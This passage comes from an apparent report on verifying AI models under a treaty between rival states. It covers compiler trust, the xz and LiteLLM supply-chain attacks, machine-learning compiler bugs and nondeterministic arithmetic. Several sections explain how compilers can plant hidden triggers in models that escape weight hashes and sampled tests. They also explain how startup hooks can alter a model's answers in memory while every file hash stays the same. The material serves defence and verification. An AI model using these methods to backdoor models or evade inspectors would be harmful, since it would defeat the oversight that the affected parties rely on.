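Its independence is more doubtful. When Carlini announced it, the compiler still called on GCC for a small part of Linux's start-up code, and it had no reliable assembler or linker (the tool that joins compiled pieces into one executable) of its own. If a tester borrowed those tools from GCC, the test would still rely partly on the software it was meant to check. Claude wrote the compiler in Rust, so an existing Rust compiler had to build it and could have infected it. Claude had presumably also seen GCC's source code during training. And GCC and Clang are now written in C++, which a C compiler cannot compile, so a tester would have to start with an old release of GCC and work forward.

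Beijing would also have little reason to trust a compiler written by an American company's model. But it could have a Chinese model write one, and at this price it could order several after the suspect compiler's executable was final. An attacker would then have to anticipate programs that did not exist when the attack began. This may be the main benefit of AI-written compilers for double-compiling.

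### What a match leaves open

A match shows that the executable corresponds to the source, but the source can still be harmful. Wheeler gives the example of a 2016 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that quietly added calls to a usage-tracking routine to the programs it compiled. Double-compiling would not normally catch this, because Microsoft had programmed the compiler to do it. Reviewers have to find such code in the source, and they may be reading the wrong source, as happened in the 2024 attack on the xz compression library.

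Careful reviewers can miss a back door even when they have the right source. In 2015 Scott Bauer, Pascal Cuoq and John Regehr showed that an attacker can write innocent-looking code that a known bug in an honest compiler turns into a back door. They demonstrated this on sudo, the program that gives Unix users administrator rights. The compiler would pass Wheeler's test, because the bug is in its source as well as its binary.

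An attacker could also, as Thompson did, put malicious code into one version of a compiler's source and delete it from the next. A state that had tested only a version from before the attack, and read only the latest source, would miss the back door. Wheeler's dissertation therefore recommends testing every release before using it to build anything.

The test covers only what the tester includes in it. Wheeler left the assembler and linker out of his GCC trial to keep it manageable, and a test of the compiler alone would have missed the back door that Malka and colleagues put into the strip utility. A tester can check the whole operating system by treating it as part of the "compiler", but needs the source code for every piece. That rules out closed products such as Nvidia's TensorRT, unless the company lets both states see the code.

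Finally, the method relies on the hardware being trustworthy. A corrupt processor could alter the result of a good compilation, or run a clean executable incorrectly years later. Using different processors for the test helps with the first problem but not the second. In principle the same kind of comparison could work for chips, but nobody can reliably establish that two chips are identical. Wheeler cites researchers who built a hardware back door that can need as little as one extra logic gate, and also cites a newer X-ray technique that might one day let designers compare a finished chip with its plans. However, chip designers are often not allowed to see the full plans, because the companies that license parts of the design keep those parts secret.

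## When the code that is shipped is not the code that was reviewed

Diverse double-compiling checks that an executable matches one copy of the source code, but reviewers may have read a different copy. Open-source projects usually develop their software in a public repository, where anyone can follow each change, and publish releases separately as source archives or ready-to-install packages. Reviewers tend to read the repository, while users install the release. Attackers exploited this gap to target the compression software xz in 2024 and LiteLLM, a tool for AI developers, in October 2026.

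### How Jia Tan took over xz

xz Utils is a set of compression tools found on nearly every Linux system. Many other programs use its library, liblzma. Software for opening TIFF images can call it, for example, so a treaty program that reads satellite pictures might well depend on it. Lasse Collin had designed the file format with some help between 2005 and 2008. In 2021 he was still looking after the software, unpaid and more or less alone.

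That October, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces what happened next through public emails and code changes. Jia Tan's second patch fixed an apparent obstacle to reproducible builds. More patches followed, and they seem fine even in retrospect.

In April 2022 strangers began to complain about the pace of work on xz. "Jigar Kumar" wrote that patches spent years on the mailing list, although Collin had accepted four of Jia Tan's. "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologized for being slow, mentioned long-term mental health problems and reminded them that xz was a hobby project. Kumar replied by asking why Collin was waiting to change maintainers. By the end of June, Collin called Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". The journalist Brian Krebs later observed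 that many of the strangers' email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. The attacker probably invented these people to put pressure on Collin.

By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the repository directly, and in March 2023 published a first release, version 5.4.2. Two days later Jia Tan arranged to receive the bug reports from Google's automated testing service. In June "Hans Jansen", another name with no history, contributed a speed improvement that the back door later attached to. In January 2024 Jia Tan moved the project's website to GitHub and so gained control of it.

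After about 28 months of mostly useful work, the attacker, Jia Tan, had become the person whose releases everyone was supposed to trust, and so didn't need to break into anything.

### From a test file to remote login

A compression library needs sample files for testing, including damaged ones. xz kept these in its repository with a note, written long before Jia Tan joined the project, explaining that people had made many of them by hand and that no better "source code" for them existed. On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added a few more files, which contained the back door in compiled and disguised form. A reviewer who opened one would have seen meaningless bytes, as they would have expected from the note.

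The files were harmless until something unpacked them. The next day, Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 as an archive that included a script missing from the repository. Maintainers often generate extra scripts for a release to save users a step, so the addition was not suspicious in itself. This script had the name of a standard one, but Jia Tan had altered it. When someone built a Debian or Fedora package from the archive, the script extracted the hidden code from the test files and added it to the finished library. Anyone who built xz from the repository got a library without the back door.

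Administrators log in to Linux machines remotely through a program called sshd, which does not normally use the compression library liblzma. But Debian, Fedora and Ubuntu had modified sshd to report to systemd, the software that starts and supervises other programs. They did this by linking it to a systemd library, which used liblzma for compressed logs. A program shares its memory with the libraries it loads, so code in liblzma could change how sshd handled a login. The attacker could then send a hidden command at the start of a connection, and the machine would run it without asking for a password. Arch Linux and NixOS had not modified sshd, so this route did not exist there.

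The distributions' engineers presumably saw this as a way to report that a service had started. Few people reviewing sshd would have thought to read a compression library too.

The attacker's route into sshd was also about to close. Systemd's developers had talked in late January about loading fewer libraries, and on 5 March they accepted a change that removed liblzma from the systemd library that sshd used. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, suspects that this made the attacker hurry.

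### Half a second

On 4 March Red Hat's systems began to show memory errors at the point where the back door started. Jia Tan published a decoy fix, then replaced the two test files with corrected versions, saying that the originals contained random data and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 came out the same day. "Hans Jansen" reappeared to ask Debian to adopt it, and Debian did on 27 March.

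Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring performance on a Debian development system when he noticed that failed logins used a surprising amount of processor time and took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He also remembered an odd memory error from a few weeks earlier. He traced the problem to liblzma, warned the distributions privately on 28 March and published his findings the next day. The back door had reached development and test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable releases that most servers run.

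Debian then stopped building packages while it rebuilt its build machines from a stable release. This was a sensible precaution because build machines use xz to unpack source code, and a malicious copy could in principle alter that code before it reached the compiler, with much the same effect as Thompson's back door.

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person. *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (Colomar, 2024) examines the time zones recorded with 690 of Jia Tan's changes. Of these, 676 have the time zone used in China, the Philippines and some neighbouring places, and the other 14 have time zones that fit Israel and parts of eastern Europe. Two changes were recorded only an hour and a half apart in places five time zones apart, so Colomar suspected that at least two people shared the account. He guessed that Jia Tan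 lived in China and worked for Israel. Rhea Karty and Simon Henniger suspected instead that the Chinese time zone was a disguise.

A time zone is a computer setting that anyone can change, so none of this is strong evidence. The patience and skill involved make a government a plausible culprit, but a well-funded private group could have done the same. In a dispute between Washington and Beijing, American officials could treat the 676 changes as evidence against China, and Chinese officials as evidence that China was framed.

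The back door was still in circulation more than a year later, in August 2025, when the security company Binarly reported finding the malicious library in dozens of images on Docker Hub, a public collection of ready-made software systems. Some were Debian images from March 2024, and other people had built the rest on top of those. Debian's maintainers left the old images online as historical records, reasoning that an attacker could use the back door only if somebody ran sshd inside one and made it reachable. That seems a fair judgement of the risk, but two states that withdrew approval of a library would still need to find every system already built with it.

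### LiteLLM's own pipeline publishes malware

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use more than a hundred AI services through one format. Organizations also run it as a gateway that stores their keys for those services. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's release pipeline, which automatically turns source code into published packages, "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, according to LiteLLM's summary.

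According to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), the attack started in May, when the company accidentally put a file containing a master key for one of its internal tools into a public repository. It quickly removed the file but never cancelled the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found an access token, which works much like a password, for the account that owned all the company's GitHub repositories. The token let the attacker skip the extra login checks that GitHub normally requires for sensitive changes.

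The same day, the attacker ran automated jobs in the company's repositories to steal two engineers' tokens, then deleted the records of those jobs. Zanki (2026) revealed this earlier stage in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain Attack*.

The attacker now had three identities and first tried to use them discreetly by proposing a change to the repository that controls releases. Only a few people could approve changes there, and the attacker could not get approval. So the attacker used the owner's token to turn off the protection and pointed the pipeline at a different source. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release Pipeline* (2026) gives that source's name as Berri-AI/litellm, while the real one is BerriAI/litellm, without the hyphen.

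A release also normally needed approval from a special account locked to a device in the company's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish bug fixes faster, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release as one engineer and approved it as another. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token.

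The malicious version appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it 27 minutes later, but LiteLLM's staff learned of it only shortly before 13:00, which was 6 a.m. in California. PyPI blocked it at 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people who could remove them.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads. The number of infected machines may be quite different, because the count includes copies fetched by mirrors and automated build systems, as Park (2026) notes in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum.

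### What the malicious version did

The compromised LiteLLM package installed three extra files. Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), traces the theft to Python's startup hooks, files that Python runs whenever it starts. The malware therefore ran even when a program did not use LiteLLM.

*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes two functions in the package. One collected login keys, cloud credentials, browser passwords and the gateway's keys for AI services, encrypted them, and sent them to litellm.dev (the company's real address is litellm.ai). The other ran in the background and every hour looked up the address of the attacker's server, repeated the theft, and downloaded and ran whatever code the server supplied.

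Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon accounts could run. Wiz recognized this as a common crime in which thieves use AI services and leave the victim with the bill. By late October no organization had publicly confirmed a breach.

A state could use the same method more subtly, to change the jointly governed model's answers. Code that runs when Python starts can run before PyTorch does and replace one of PyTorch's functions in memory. The hashes of the model's weights and of every PyTorch file on the disk would stay the same. Disconnecting the machines from the internet would prevent the theft of data over the network but would not protect the model's answers. To detect the change, inspectors would need to hash the whole installation and look for files that should not be there.

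### What a valid signature fails to prove

LiteLLM had strengthened its release process only months before. In March 2026 someone had uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI. *LiteLLM Got Owned, and Your Dependencies Might Be Next* (Hopper, 2026) noted the same day that there were no corresponding releases on GitHub. The packages were available for about 40 minutes, according to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026).

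Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists the company's responses. The company moved releases into a separate repository and began signing its Docker images. It also adopted PyPI's "trusted publishing", in which PyPI verifies the pipeline's identity for each release and issues it a short-lived token, so there is no permanent upload password to steal.

*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a guide from Mozilla.ai, recommends the same approach but wrongly claims that it prevents anyone from using a compromised developer account to publish a malicious package. Trusted publishing stops an attacker from going around the official pipeline, but the attacker in October had taken control of that pipeline.

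A provenance attestation is a signed record of how a file was built. It typically gives the file's hash, the repository and exact version of the build instructions, and the service that ran them. The pipeline or build service issues the record automatically, so a thief who has only an upload password cannot produce a valid one. If LiteLLM had issued attestations in March, a user who required one would have rejected both malicious versions.

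In October an accurate attestation might still have been of little use, because the official pipeline did build the package. An attestation that recorded only that would have looked normal. If it also recorded where the pipeline got its source, it would have named Berri-AI, and a program that compared this with the approved name could have refused the package. But the attacker could have avoided the mismatch by putting the malicious source in a side branch of the real repository, which the owner's token allowed. A checker would then have needed a list of approved source versions, not just an approved repository.

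Since November, LiteLLM's pipeline has obtained a new, short-lived signing certificate for each release instead of using a stored key. This leaves no stored key to steal, but it would not have prevented the October attack, because the pipeline itself signed what the attacker gave it.

The signatures on the malicious xz releases were valid for an even simpler reason. Jia Tan was a maintainer and signed them.

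### Six defences against the two attacks

The table assumes that someone applied each defence competently before installing the software.

| Defence | xz 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 | LiteLLM 1.107.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the source in the repository | Would probably have missed it: the altered script was absent and the test files were unreadable | Would have missed it: the public source was clean |
| Comparing the release with the repository | Would have exposed the altered script, among many harmless extra files | Would have exposed a changed build setting and three extra files |
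| Reproducible builds | Would have missed it if everyone started from the release archive; could have caught it if someone started from the repository | Would have caught it: a build from the public source lacks the three files |
| Diverse double-compiling | Would have missed it: the compiler was honest | Would have missed it for the same reason |
| Signatures | Would have missed it: a legitimate maintainer signed the release | Would have missed it: the official pipeline signed the release |
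| Waiting a week | Would have missed it: discovery took 34 days | Would have caught it: discovery took 27 minutes |

Comparing the release with the repository is the most effective check, but it takes more work than the table suggests. Singh's company compared the hash of every file in LiteLLM's source archive with the public repository. The archive matched a version slightly later than the one labelled 1.107.0, apart from five edited files. Four of the edits also appeared in legitimate releases. The fifth added the line `data = "cook"` to a settings file, which made the build tool include a folder called "cook". The folder's contents appeared only in the finished packages, so a checker who looked at the source archive alone would have had one short line to notice.

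Anyone checking the xz archive would have had to account for every generated script in it. Arch Linux and the operating system Haiku responded to the attack by building from the repository instead of the archive, so that they build the same code that reviewers read. An attacker with Jia Tan's rights could still put the malicious script into the repository, but reviewers would then have a chance to see it.

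The value of a reproducible build also depends on which source is used. If the United States and China had each built xz 5.6.0 from the official archive, they could have obtained identical libraries containing the same back door, and the matching hashes would have reassured them. With LiteLLM, a rebuild from the public source would have differed from the published package. But rebuilds of PyPI packages rarely match exactly even without an attack, so users who saw only that the hashes differed might have ignored the mismatch. To detect the attack, they would have needed to open both packages and find the extra files.

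Diverse double-compiling was unlikely to help against either attack, because neither attacker had tampered with a compiler. The hidden script in xz switched itself off unless the builder was using GCC, so a build with another compiler would have been clean. But comparing the two libraries would have shown little, since different compilers produce different output anyway.

### Letting others go first

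Delayed adoption means not installing a release until it has been public for a set time. It requires almost no resources and no access to the supplier. Waiting one day would have kept out both of the year's attacks on LiteLLM. For xz, users would have needed to wait 34 days after version 5.6.0, or 20 days after 5.6.1. Debian's stable release adopts new versions far more slowly than that, which is why its users were safe.

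Waiting to install a new release works only if someone else examines it in the meantime. Freund found the xz back door because he was running a development version that cautious users avoid. If everyone had waited 34 days, he would not have been running it. Security companies examine new PyPI releases as they appear (Upwind needed less than half an hour), so this is less of a problem for PyPI packages.

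For two rival states, the more serious weakness is that a back door aimed at a jointly governed model might do nothing anywhere else. LiteLLM's attacker wanted as many passwords as possible and was bound to attract attention. Code that reacts only to a certain pattern of radar reflectors would cause other users no trouble, so the states might learn nothing from waiting a year. Even the xz back door, which could open a very large number of machines, was discovered through side effects that a more careful attacker might have avoided.

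Delay also leaves known security holes open. LiteLLM warns that AI agents can use a public fix to work out an attack before users have upgraded. For the most severe holes, it now plans to give organizations the fix privately before publishing it. Park reports that LiteLLM was already sending enterprise customers one such fix in October, ahead of public disclosure on the 27th. Rival states could hardly accept that arrangement unless both received the fix at the same time, because whichever got it first would learn how to attack the other's copy.

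They could instead agree to wait a month before installing ordinary updates but install security fixes at once. An attacker would then have a strong reason to present a malicious update as an urgent fix. Jia Tan had already done something similar by describing the improved back door as a correction to some test files. LiteLLM had loosened its approval rule that week to get bug fixes out faster.

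## How machine-learning compilers change the model they compile

A machine-learning compiler rewrites a model so that it runs faster on one kind of chip. PyTorch can run the model without this step, but more slowly. Jia Tan and LiteLLM's attacker had to secretly add code to a release, but a compiler changes the model in normal use. Two states could therefore approve the weights, the framework and the compiler, and still get their answers from a calculation that neither has reviewed.

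### From a graph to code for one chip

A machine-learning compiler first turns the model into a graph. Each node is an operation, such as a multiplication, and the links show where each result goes next. Li, Li and colleagues describe PyTorch's compiler in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026). One component extracts the graph from the model's Python code while that code runs. Another optimizes the graph and writes a new program, in Triton for graphics chips or C++ for ordinary processors. Another compiler (GCC or Clang for C++) then turns that program into an executable.

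These graphs can be very large. Google's XLA compiler prepares models for several kinds of chip, including TPUs, the company's own AI chips. In *XLA from the Trenches*, Cano, Saadat and colleagues (2026) sampled about 200,000 graphs that Google runs on one generation of TPU and found that more than 40% had over 10,000 nodes.

The most important optimization is fusion, which combines several operations into one kernel. An AI chip can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from its main memory. If a model multiplies a large table by 0.1 and then adds 0.3, a simple program writes the intermediate table to main memory and reads it back. A fused kernel does both steps while the numbers are still in the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units. The whole table won't fit there, so the compiler also cuts it into tiles, which the kernel processes in a loop. The largest fused kernels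 in Google's sample combined about 5,900 operations.

Once the compiler has fused two operations, it can often simplify them too. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give an example with only two operations. The first computes 0.1*x* + 0.3. The second subtracts 0.1 and divides by the square root of 1:

M(*x*) = ((0.1*x* + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0

The open-source compiler TVM works out the constants in advance and produces

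C(*x*) = 0.1*x* + 0.2.

The two formulas are algebraically equivalent but can give different answers on a chip, because the chip rounds after each step and the formulas have different steps. Suppose a chip kept only three significant digits and *x* were 7.46. The original would add 0.746 and 0.3 to get 1.046, round that to 1.05, and end with 0.950. The compiled version would add 0.746 and 0.2 to get 0.946.

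The compiled answer happens to be the exact one here, so a difference from the original doesn't mean the compiler has made the model worse. But with an alert threshold of 0.948, the original would raise an alert and the compiled version would not.

### Three standards of sameness

Chen and colleagues define three ways a compiled model C could be equivalent to the original model M. They use classifiers, which are models that score each category and choose the one with the highest score.

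| Standard | What must match | For which inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic equivalence | Every score: M(*x*) = C(*x*) | All possible inputs |
| Decision equivalence | The category with the highest score | All possible inputs |
| Observable decision equivalence | The category with the highest score | A finite sample, usually random |

They then tested PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime with three image classifiers, on an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics chip. For each of the 18 combinations, they ran 100 randomly chosen images through the model before and after compilation. Compilation changed the scores in every combination, with the largest difference in each between about 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶, but it never changed a decision. All 18 compiled models therefore failed the strictest standard and met the loosest.

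The relevant standard for a treaty is decision equivalence, which nobody can establish by trying inputs one at a time because there are too many possible images. Agreement on a sample of 100 images supports a much weaker claim. A compiled model that disagreed with the original on 3% of images would still have about a 5% chance of agreeing on 100 in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰). So 100 matches are reasonable evidence that the disagreement rate is below 3%, but poor evidence that it is below 1%.

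The small sample was unlikely to detect disagreements as rare as those reported later in the same paper. On the full test sets, ordinary compiled models disagreed with their originals on up to 0.06% of images. At that rate, a random sample of 100 images would contain no disagreements about 94% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million, a tester would need about three million images with no disagreements.

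Rounding changes a model's decision only if it shifts the scores by more than the gap between the top two. Inputs with such a small gap are rare in a random sample but not hard to find deliberately. Chen and colleagues examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, a public collection. In 31 of them, they found input patterns that changed the model's prediction after compilation, although nobody had planted them.

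A sample is even weaker evidence of how a model will handle inputs that a rival has chosen. In *ImpNet* (2022), Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues showed that a malicious compiler can give a model a hidden trigger that is absent from its training data and weights. Chen and colleagues showed that an official, unmodified compiler can also produce a model with a hidden trigger if someone has crafted the original model for that purpose.

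The malicious compiler resembles Thompson's, and the two states could look for it by reading its source code and checking that the executable matches. In Chen and colleagues' case, those checks would find nothing wrong, because the compiler has not been tampered with. The hash of the weights would also match, and tests of the original model would miss the trigger, which has no effect until after compilation. The state that supplies the weights is therefore as much a suspect as the one that supplies the compiler. Clifford and colleagues conclude that users need to know where every part of the system came from, including the data, the compiler and the hardware specification. Rival states might manage that for a model they trained together, but are unlikely to for one that either state supplied already trained.

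### How Claude lost its most probable word

The best-documented failure of a machine-learning compiler in daily use was an accident. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Google's TPUs, Nvidia's graphics chips and Amazon's Trainium chips, and aims for the same answer quality on all of them. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three separate faults, one of them a bug in the XLA compiler.

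Before Claude picks each word, the software discards the least likely candidates to avoid nonsense, keeping just enough of the most likely ones to make up 99% or 99.9% of the probability. This requires ranking the words, which is complicated on TPUs because the model is too big for one chip and the probabilities are spread over many.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable word when the randomness setting was zero, which is when Claude should always choose that word. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but part of the TPU works natively with 32-bit numbers. By default, the compiler, XLA, may carry out some steps at the higher precision to save time. Because only some steps had the extra precision, two steps that should have agreed on the most probable word could disagree, and the word disappeared from the list of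 candidates. Anthropic added a workaround.

Anthropic released a rewrite of this code on 25 or 26 August 2025 (it gives both dates) that dealt with the mismatch in precision. Its engineers believed they had fixed the cause, so they removed the workaround, which had also been hiding another bug. To rank words quickly, the software used an XLA operation called approximate top-k, which finds the most probable words but accepts some mistakes among the least probable. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chip handles together), the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, and the most probable word could be lost again.

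Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and undid the change there on 4 September. It later noticed that complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern and undid the change there on 12 September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, also lists some requests to Sonnet 4 as affected. The engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but they undid the change there as a precaution.

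The bug was hard to isolate because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether the engineers had debugging tools switched on. The same question could get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Anthropic eventually reduced the problem to a short program that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors.

Anthropic's usual tests did not catch the decline that users had noticed. The company says its evaluations were too noisy, and that Claude often recovers from a single mistake, such as a badly chosen word. During the same weeks, one of the two other faults sent some requests to the wrong servers, and the other occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Users on different platforms therefore reported different problems at different rates, which looked like random variation.

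Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic restricts its engineers' access to users' conversations, so they often could not see the exchanges that had gone wrong. The problem would be worse for a treaty model. If the model misread a secret image of a missile base, the inspected state would probably refuse to give that image to the foreign engineers who maintain the compiler.

Anthropic replaced the approximate operation with an exact one and moved some other steps to 32-bit precision. It had chosen the approximate version for speed, but found during the investigation that the exact one was no longer much slower. It also worked with Google on the compiler bug, developed more sensitive evaluations, and promised to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer,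 Mike Hearn, who thought the company relied too heavily on evaluations and seemed to lack small tests of individual components. His criticism is fair, because a test that compared the approximate ranking with an exact one, at the batch sizes Anthropic used, would have been much more likely to expose the bug than a benchmark of Claude's overall ability.

Anthropic triggered the bug by changing its own code. If two states froze their compiler but allowed improvements to the program that calls it, they could trigger a similar bug.

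### Hundreds of bugs in well-tested compilers

Bjarke Roune, who led software development for Google's third-generation TPU, thinks XLA has the most comprehensive tests of any machine-learning compiler. According to Cano and colleagues, it has nearly 200,000 test cases, and a full pass takes well over a million runs because many of the cases run on several kinds of hardware. Their team at Google still found and fixed over 142 bugs and had another 103 fixes under review. Most of the bugs silently produced wrong numbers.

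The team found the compiler's errors in several ways. It generated random programs and compared the TPU's results with those of a slower reference program. It also used a system that Google already ran every day to find the fastest way of cutting tables into tiles. That system tried thousands of unusual arrangements, so the team had it check that they all gave the same answer. Most recently, the team used AI agents to read the compiler's code, write tests for it and draft repairs for people to review.

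In one bug, the compiler numbered positions in a list with 8-bit integers, which repeat every 256 places, so an instruction to change item 5 also changed item 261. Another bug affected kernels that added up a total over several visits to the same tile. To save a few bytes, the compiler left out the record of visited tiles whenever it classed that record as unnecessary. The classification was sometimes wrong, and the second visit then overwrote the running total instead of adding to it. After a compiler update exposed this bug, one customer's quality scores fell by a factor of 100. Daily checks had flagged the problem a few days earlier, but nobody had fixed it.

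A third bug disappeared when engineers tried to inspect it in the usual way. A model rounded some numbers to 16 bits and subtracted the rounded copies from the originals to measure the rounding error. The compiler skipped the rounding, so all 131,072 results were zero. Engineers usually investigate by splitting the fused kernel and inspecting the values in between, but splitting this one sent those values through 16-bit memory, which restored the rounding and corrected the results. Google's engineers found the fault by halting the chip partway through the intact kernel and reading its registers. Google designs the chip, so they had the tools and documentation to do this, but inspectors from another country would need the supplier's help.

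Li and colleagues found that silent wrong answers from PyTorch's compiler made up 19.2% of all high-priority problems reported for PyTorch in a year. One such bug stopped a large language model, OLMo, from training properly. In another of the 116 confirmed bugs they studied, a model was supposed to return the next number in a list each time it ran. The correct sequence was 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, but the compiled model returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 because the compiler had reused an old version of the computation graph. Running the model only once would not have revealed the error. Five leading test tools together detected only 33.8% of the bugs in the researchers' benchmark.

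Nvidia's ptxas, which handles the last step of compiling code for the company's graphics chips, is closed-source. Lebar (2026), in *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, had AI write a program to test it and expected to find a handful of bugs after a few weeks. Within three days he had 40 programs that ptxas compiled incorrectly, and a week later he had about 80. He found bugs in AMD's open-source equivalent at roughly the same rate. AMD soon fixed five of them, and Lebar could apply those fixes immediately or could have written his own. Users of ptxas have to wait for Nvidia to fix its bugs.

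Academic groups have found more compiler bugs. In *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that a single fault could account for as much as 98.6% of a test run's crash reports, then built a tool that avoids rediscovering known bugs. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) describes OATest, a tool that generates programs likely to trigger a compiler's optimizations.

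| Testers | Compiler | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cano and colleagues | XLA for TPUs | Over 142 bugs fixed, 103 more fixes under review |
| Li and colleagues | PyTorch | 23 new bugs, 14 of them high priority |
| Feng and colleagues | TVM, PyTorch, ONNX Runtime | 25 new bugs, 24 of them within a month |
| *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* | TVM, ONNX Runtime | 56 new bugs in two weeks, 42 of them confirmed |
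| Lebar | ptxas | About 80 miscompiled programs in about ten days |

These figures show that an ordinary search still finds new faults in every major compiler these groups tested. They can't be used to rank the compilers, because the totals depend on how hard people looked. Some totals also include crashes, which are less dangerous because the operator notices them, and several of Lebar's programs may share one underlying bug.

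With so many bugs still to be found, a state may not need to plant a back door. It could search for existing bugs, keep the useful ones secret and arrange for its own sites to produce images that trigger them. Lebar's experience suggests that such a search is now cheap. He spent more than $10,000 in a few hours having AI agents read the source of the open compilers, and this revealed at least one serious fault that random testing would have been unlikely to find. The other state can search too, but if it has only the executable, it can't have agents read the source.

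### What a state may infer from a passed test

Suppose Beijing runs 10,000 satellite images through a model before and after compilation, and every decision matches. It can reasonably conclude that, on the chip, compiler version and settings it tested, the two versions disagree on fewer than about three in 10,000 similar images. This might not hold for other batch sizes, as Anthropic's case shows, or for a model that has been running for a week, if the compiler has a fault like the one that repeated the number 5. Beijing should therefore test the compiled model under the conditions in which the inspectors will use it.

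If a compiled model matches the original on test images, a state still can't conclude that the compiled model will judge Washington's missile bases correctly. Washington decides what those bases look like from above, so images of them are not a random sample. A match also shows only that the two models agree, and the original could itself contain a back door.

Comparing scores as well as decisions would help. If scores normally differ by a millionth and one image produces a difference of a tenth, something other than ordinary rounding probably caused it, even if the decision is the same. The states could also agree that people will decide whenever the top two scores are nearly tied. That would deal with most disagreements caused by rounding, but not with a bug like the one in approximate top-k, which could discard the leading candidate however far ahead it was.

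The two states do have one advantage over Anthropic, which must answer millions of people quickly. A treaty model might examine a few thousand images a week, so each could take several minutes. The states could run every image a second time without the machine-learning compiler and investigate any important difference. They might even do without the compiler entirely. That would avoid the faults in this section that come from fusing and rearranging a model, but the framework would still call the chip maker's own kernels, many of which are closed and built with the same low-level tools.

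## How routine updates change a model's answers, and how to detect the change

The TPU fault that made Claude lose its most probable word was a bug, but an update to a library of GPU kernels can change a model's answers even when neither version has a bug. The new version may add the same numbers in a different order, and the order affects the total because a chip rounds after each addition. Two states that compare a model before and after an update need to know what differences a legitimate update would cause, so that they can tell rounding from sabotage.

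### From a rounded sum to a different answer

AI chips do much of their arithmetic in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Between 1 and 2, bfloat16 numbers come in steps of 1/128, or about 0.0078, and the chip rounds anything in between to the nearest step. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, which should come to 1.0043. Starting with the two small numbers gives

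0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043, then 0.0043 + 1 = 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.

Starting with the 1 gives

1 + 0.0016 = 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, then 1 + 0.0027 = 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

In the second order, each small number is too small to change the total on its own. Longer sums have more possible results. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a program that added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The total should have been zero, but the program got 102 different totals. A multiplication inside a language model can add up thousands of products.

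Suppose the first sum is a model's score for the word "moved" in a reply that begins "The chain has", and the word "not" scores exactly 1. If the chip adds the small numbers first, "moved" scores higher, at 1.0078. If it starts with the 1, the two words tie, and the software picks whichever comes first in the model's vocabulary, say "not". The model computes each new word from all the words before it, so the reply with "moved" goes on to describe a truck leaving the store, while the reply with "not" explains why nothing happened.

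Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. The software always chose the most probable word, so the two answers diverged there.

One study tested four models in 12 set-ups that differed only in the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. A small reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, was the worst affected. On a set of 500 maths problems, more than 90% of its answers differed somewhere between set-ups. On AIME, a harder contest, its score had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers typically varied by about 9,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

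The 9-point difference exaggerates the change, because AIME has only 30 problems and a single changed answer moves the score by more than 3 points. On the 500 problems, the same model's score varied by only about 1 point. Its overall ability hardly changed, although most of its answers did. A company might accept that, but a state accused of moving missiles will care whether the particular answer used against it would change.

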